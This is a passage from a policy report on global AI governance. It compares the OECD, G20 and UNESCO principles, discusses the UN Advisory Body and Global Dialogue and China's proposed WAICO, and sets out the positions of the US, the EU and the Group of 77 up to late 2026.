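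Since 2024 the agency has had a second excuse for not giving the plain explanation, which it now owes only "where feasible and useful". The OECD did not attach that condition to the separate clause on information for challenging an output, so the applicant should still get enough to contest the refusal. But the principles do not specify who would hear the challenge. An agency that refuses to cooperate faces no penalty from the OECD, which reports on governments' policies and does not take up individual cases.

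In a G20 country outside the OECD system, such as Indonesia, the applicant could cite the same 2019 wording. But the G20 annex does not define "AI actors", so an agency could argue that the term means only the companies that make AI. Its government would also never have to report on the practice.

Under UNESCO's Recommendation, the agency should ask whether AI is appropriate for the job before it buys a system, and the state should prohibit the system if using it would violate human rights obligations. The Recommendation lists welfare among the sensitive uses whose social and economic effects an oversight authority should monitor. The developer should commit to explainable algorithms and make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid discriminatory results.

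Under UNESCO's Recommendation, the agency should tell the applicant after the refusal that AI informed the decision and give the reasons. The applicant should also be able to write to a designated member of staff who can "review and correct the decision". Neither the Panel nor the OECD described an appeal so concretely. If the system discriminated, the applicant should have an effective remedy.

But the applicant cannot sue under the UNESCO Recommendation either. States are supposed to create "strong enforcement mechanisms", and where a state has not, the agency and the developer can ignore the text without consequence. The applicant's chances depend on national administrative, equality and data protection law. A lawyer, ombudsman or journalist could quote the Recommendation to argue that the agency had fallen short of what its government accepted in 2021, which may embarrass a minister but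 would not restore the benefit.

### How UNESCO carries out its text

UNESCO promised governments two main tools. A readiness assessment helps a country judge how prepared it is to apply the Recommendation, covering its laws, regulators, science, economy, education, infrastructure and culture. An ethical impact assessment examines a particular AI system. UNESCO published methods for both in 2023, and dozens of governments have since begun or completed a readiness assessment.

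These assessments are for "interested" states, a word that was not in the experts' draft, so a government with something to hide can decline to take part. Even a frank assessment describes a country's institutions at one moment, so it cannot show whether applicants for benefits get explanations, or whether a government changed anything because of the UNESCO Recommendation. Countries could have raised their scores on the discarded index without improving much else, but the index would have let outsiders compare governments and ask why some were behind.

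States are also supposed to monitor their own policies "credibly and transparently". The Recommendation suggests ways to do this, such as an ethics commission or an observatory, but it leaves the choice to them and sets no date for a report. UNESCO's constitution more generally requires members to report on what they have done about the agency's recommendations, at times that the General Conference decides. As at the OECD, much of the evidence therefore comes from the governments being assessed. UNESCO also offered to develop a method for evaluating whether AI ethics policies work, both before and after governments introduce them. Such evaluations would be more informative than a count of strategies, provided that governments publish the results.

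### The United States leaves, returns and leaves again

The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, was not a member of UNESCO from 31 December 2018 until July 2023, when it rejoined under President Joe Biden. American officials argued that their absence had let China gain influence over UNESCO's work, including its standards for AI. The United States had joined GPAI three years earlier for much the same reason.

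In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO again, effective 31 December 2026. It objected to what it called UNESCO's divisive social and cultural causes and to the admission of Palestine as a member state.

Leaving UNESCO does not remove any legal obligation on AI, because the Recommendation never created one. The United States will, however, have no vote if members revise the text, and will not owe UNESCO reports as a member. It still belongs to the OECD and adheres to its principles, so it remains politically committed to explanations and human oversight. It has no comparable commitment on social scoring, mass surveillance or appeal to a designated official, which appear only in UNESCO's text.

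## Who coordinates: the UN's claim and its rivals, 2020 to 2026

In June 2020, while UNESCO's experts were still drafting, Guterres published his response to the Panel, the *Road map for digital cooperation* (United Nations, 2020). Seven of the Roadmap's 96 paragraphs deal with AI. Guterres listed three problems. Developing countries were "largely absent from or not well-represented" in most prominent forums on AI. More than 160 sets of AI principles existed, but no common platform brought them together. Public authorities needed more expertise to oversee the technology.

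In a footnote, Guterres described GPAI as led by "a coalition of mainly like-minded Member States", and offered UNESCO's work on ethics as an example of how the UN could include everyone. The Panel had left out the OECD's work on AI altogether. Guterres mentioned the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, but did not name the OECD AI Principles in these paragraphs.

The Roadmap also settled how the UN would read Recommendation 3C's statement that machines should not make life and death decisions. Guterres wrote that this matched his own call for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He did not take up the broader reading, which could cover decisions in hospitals or welfare offices.

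His remedy was an advisory body of governments, UN agencies, companies, academics and civil society groups. It would give guidance on AI cooperation, share good practice and discuss technical standards, "while taking into account existing mandates and institutions". It would have no power to merge or rank the 160 sets of principles.

### The three-year wait

The UN's AI Advisory Body began work only in October 2023, according to its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024). A vacancy was probably part of the reason. Guterres had promised to appoint an Envoy on Technology in 2021, but his first choice went on leave within days of the appointment that January, and he did not name a successor until June 2022.

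AI also became much more urgent for governments after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The UN's AI Advisory Body noted that international initiatives had "accelerated sharply since 2023" as a result. When the body started, the G7 was about to publish its code of conduct for AI developers, and the United Kingdom was preparing to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

The new body also differed from the one in the Roadmap in that its members, like those of the Panel, served in a personal capacity. They described their report as a "majority consensus" and did not expect each member to endorse every point.

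### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

For *Governing AI for Humanity*, the Advisory Body checked which countries had joined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. The report's best-known finding is that seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none.

The sample consisted of the OECD AI Principles, the G20 AI Principles, a GPAI declaration, a G7 statement, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Because the G7 has only seven members, at most seven countries could have been party to all of them. The G20 copied its principles from the OECD, and GPAI was set up to put the OECD's principles into practice, so a country without ties to the OECD was likely to be left out of several.

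The figure of 118 is more informative, though it also depends on what counts as participation. The Advisory Body did not count a country as a participant merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. That is reasonable, since a seat for the African Union does not give each member a say, but it makes the gap look wider.

Leaving out UNESCO's Recommendation matters much more. The 193 states that adopted it in 2021 included nearly all of the 118, so counting it would have reduced the number of countries in none of the initiatives to almost zero. The number in all of them might have fallen to six, because the United States was outside UNESCO at the time. The Advisory Body disclosed in a footnote that it had left out the Recommendation and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI.

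By this count, then, most countries were outside the smaller groups, but many of them had helped make international norms for AI by negotiating UNESCO's text. Guterres later said that the UN's new forum would give every country "a seat at the table of AI" for the first time, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. UNESCO had offered almost every country a seat five years earlier, but most had no place in the smaller groups, where the richest AI powers did much of their talking.

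The Advisory Body also criticized the UN itself. In a survey of 57 UN entities, the 44 that replied reported 50 documents on AI governance. The Advisory Body concluded that none of the agencies covered the subject comprehensively and that their work had developed "without an overarching strategy".

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange for technical standards and a network to provide training and computing resources, among other things. A small AI office reporting to the Secretary-General would connect this work. The body did not propose an agency with powers to monitor or enforce, having heard in its consultations that such functions would first need treaties and that nobody had yet made the case for them.

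### One centre or many

Scholars were already debating whether AI needed a central institution before the Roadmap. Cihon and colleagues compared AI with trade, climate and other fields and found arguments on both sides. A central body has more influence over states and competing organisations. It also saves money, especially for poorer governments and civil society groups that cannot send people to every meeting. Without one, institutions can work against each other. For years the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that climate negotiators wanted to cut.

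But central bodies are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central body may also fail to adapt, or a powerful interest may capture it. It also has to choose between wide membership and strict rules, because strict rules put states off joining.

Two other considerations could favour either a central body or separate institutions. Governments can choose the forum that suits them, which may break a deadlock or help them avoid commitments. Separate institutions may also coordinate without a central authority, though in trade this took decades. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and recommended monitoring whether existing bodies conflicted, cooperated or filled gaps. They suggested that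 the OECD's observatory or the board of UN agency heads could review the results, but either would then have been assessing its own performance.

In *Mapping global AI governance* (2021), Lewin Schmitt described a fragmented field that was starting to centre on the OECD. The spread of the OECD's definition of AI since then supports his view on technical concepts, but less so on politics, because governments can adopt a definition without accepting the OECD as a coordinator.

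More recent work describes AI governance as a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no agreed hierarchy. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg examined more than a hundred AI institutions in 2025 and found them concentrated in Europe and only weakly specialised by function. Weak specialisation is a concern because institutions that do similar things have more reason to compete.

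Guey and colleagues compared 15 institutions and texts. They scored each one by adding up its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. The OECD AI Principles and GPAI scored −1, the UN's new bodies 0 and UNESCO's Recommendation +1. The exact scores deserve little weight, since three themes raise the total and only two lower it, and the researchers have not tested whether other coders would agree with them. Still, it is plausible that bodies with wide membership give more attention to development.

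### Does a smaller group work better?

The time each set of principles took gives a rough test of these arguments. The OECD adopted its text about a year after forming an expert group. UNESCO, with more than five times as many members and a pandemic in between, took two years from mandate to adoption. Near-universal membership seems to have added about a year, which is not long for a document meant to last.

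However, the smaller organisation has been quicker to revise its texts. The OECD changed its definition of AI a year after ChatGPT appeared and its principles six months later, while UNESCO still relies on its 2021 text. But small groups can stall too. Canada and France took 18 months to launch GPAI after announcing it, largely because one G7 government objected.

The OECD began with an advantage in expertise. Cihon and colleagues observed in 2020 that leading AI companies had joined its expert group but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. The OECD now draws on more than 500 specialists through GPAI. But a universal organisation can recruit experts too, and the UN has since done so.

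UNESCO's Recommendation is detailed but not binding, so it does not refute the idea that involving more countries makes rules weaker. An attempt by almost every country to negotiate binding limits on AI would be a harder test of that idea.

The strongest argument the UN's AI Advisory Body made for universal membership concerned which subjects get discussed. It found that major initiatives gave relatively little attention to access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict, all priorities for some regions. It accepted that selective groups were understandable while countries were still experimenting. Small groups seem better suited to work such as definitions and reporting forms, which others can adopt later, but they are poorly placed to set priorities for the rest of the world.

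Neither arrangement solves the problem of powerful states that refuse to cooperate. As Cihon and colleagues write, "The problem may not be structural, but geopolitical." A new universal forum can even add to the burden on poor countries if the older meetings continue.

### From the Compact to Geneva

In September 2024, within days of the Advisory Body's final report, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. In it they committed to two of the body's ideas, a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly approved the terms for both on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus, according to the United Nations.

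The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), which is separate from the Panel of 2018 to 2019, assesses evidence but cannot make rules. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance cannot make rules either. Its purpose, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and hold inclusive discussions on AI governance.

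The mandate takes account of work elsewhere. According to the United Nations, governments are to discuss how different national approaches can fit together, and to address gaps in expertise by "leveraging existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms". That clause names no organisation and sets no rule for which should give way when two do the same job. Guterres promised that the Dialogue would complement the work of the OECD and the G7, but that promise does not settle the question either.

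The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 for three-year terms. They first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, which is fast by UN standards. Their central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Policymakers also face a dilemma, according to the website for the *Preliminary Report*, because they need scientific evidence but it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

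Five days later the Dialogue opened in Geneva. More than 3,000 people came, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. About 30 of the UN's 193 member states sent no delegation, although Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* described all 193 as sitting at the same table. Attendance was still far broader than the membership of the OECD or GPAI.

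The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. They saw convergence on AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for cooperation. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they wanted "greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives" and called the UN a "distinctive convening platform" for that work. This claim is modest, because the UN would bring organisations together without asking any of them to report to it.

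### What the OECD and UNESCO do there

The OECD takes part in the UN process from outside. In comments to the UN's Advisory Body, the OECD (2024) asked it to build on existing frameworks and suggested that it use the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD (2026) made the same case at greater length in its submission to the Dialogue. It asked the Dialogue to avoid duplication and to draw on OECD definitions, the OECD's format for reporting AI incidents and its policy database, which had grown to more than 2,200 initiatives.

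The OECD saw the Dialogue's value as "broadening existing policy deliberations to a wider global audience" and extending the reach of existing frameworks. On this view, the UN would provide the audience for discussions whose content came in large part from the OECD and others. That would avoid repeated work, but countries outside the OECD would be discussing concepts they had little part in developing. The OECD also asked that organisations outside the UN system have a place in the Dialogue.

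UNESCO has a more official role. It leads the Dialogue's joint secretariat with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), supported by two offices in the UN Secretariat. The two agencies also lead a working group on AI of more than 60 UN entities. In 2019 the Panel had listed both as running their own AI initiatives, so the arrangement has two potential rivals working together.

It has not yet coordinated the UN's own work. At Geneva a UNESCO official presented data on 623 AI initiatives across 66 UN entities. Only 87, or 14%, involved more than one entity, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Some projects do not need a partner, but the figure suggests that the duplication the Panel complained about could easily continue. The agencies' main response so far is an online hub where governments can look up what each UN body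 offers.

### What governments want

The United States is the clearest opponent of a coordinating role for the UN. At the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and CSIS found that no other country objected. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the Scientific Panel's members, while 117 countries voted in favour and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations.

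The American position hardened that month. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that bureaucracies and central control would hold back adoption. Neither of the UN's new bodies can control anything, so his argument makes more sense as a warning about what they might become. The United States also remains in the OECD and GPAI, so in practice it accepts some international coordination, at least in smaller groups where it has more influence.

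China supports the UN's bodies and is also setting up its own organization. It voted for the Scientific Panel, as did Russia and America's European allies, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. China proposes that WAICO admit any sovereign state, whatever its values, and concentrate on giving poorer countries access to AI. The founding members of GPAI, by contrast, appealed to shared democratic values.

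Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reported that as of June 2026 WAICO had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but China had not specified the organisation's budget or voting rules. They thought WAICO was most likely to become a forum where developing countries agree on positions to take elsewhere. If so, it could strengthen those countries at the UN, but it could also give China a forum to turn to whenever UN talks go against it. Chinese officials present the UN as the main venue for global rules, but an organisation open to every state would compete with the UN for the same members.

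The European Union supports the Dialogue but does not ask it to take charge. In its Geneva statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU said that the Scientific Panel must work "free of any external pressure or influence" and that companies, academics and civil society needed a real part in the discussions. It also offered to share its experience of regulating AI. The EU already has its own binding rules and a seat in GPAI, so it needs the UN as a rule-maker less than countries with neither do.

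Developing countries claim the largest role for the UN. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 states, Uruguay called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. The Group of 77 (2026) described AI as "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for training, technology transfer and voluntary funding. In February it had expressed regret that anyone called a vote on the Scientific Panel.

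The bloc also insisted on "full respect for national sovereignty" and "policy space", so it does not want the UN to tell its members how to regulate either. Its statement mentions neither the OECD nor WAICO. It mainly wants coordination to help its members get money, computing power and expertise, which the Dialogue has no budget to provide. The group said that the number of meetings would not be the measure of success.

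### Preparing for New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, informed by the Scientific Panel's next annual report. This time the co-chairs must hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva summary was the co-chairs' own account, and no government had to accept it. A text agreed by governments would carry more weight but be much easier to block or water down.

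The Geneva co-chairs had already acknowledged that views differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Their successors, appointed on 16 October 2026, come from countries at opposite ends of the Advisory Body's count of participation in seven initiatives. South Korea belongs to the OECD, the G20 and GPAI, and hosted one of the summits included in that count. Saint Kitts and Nevis had joined none of the seven initiatives.
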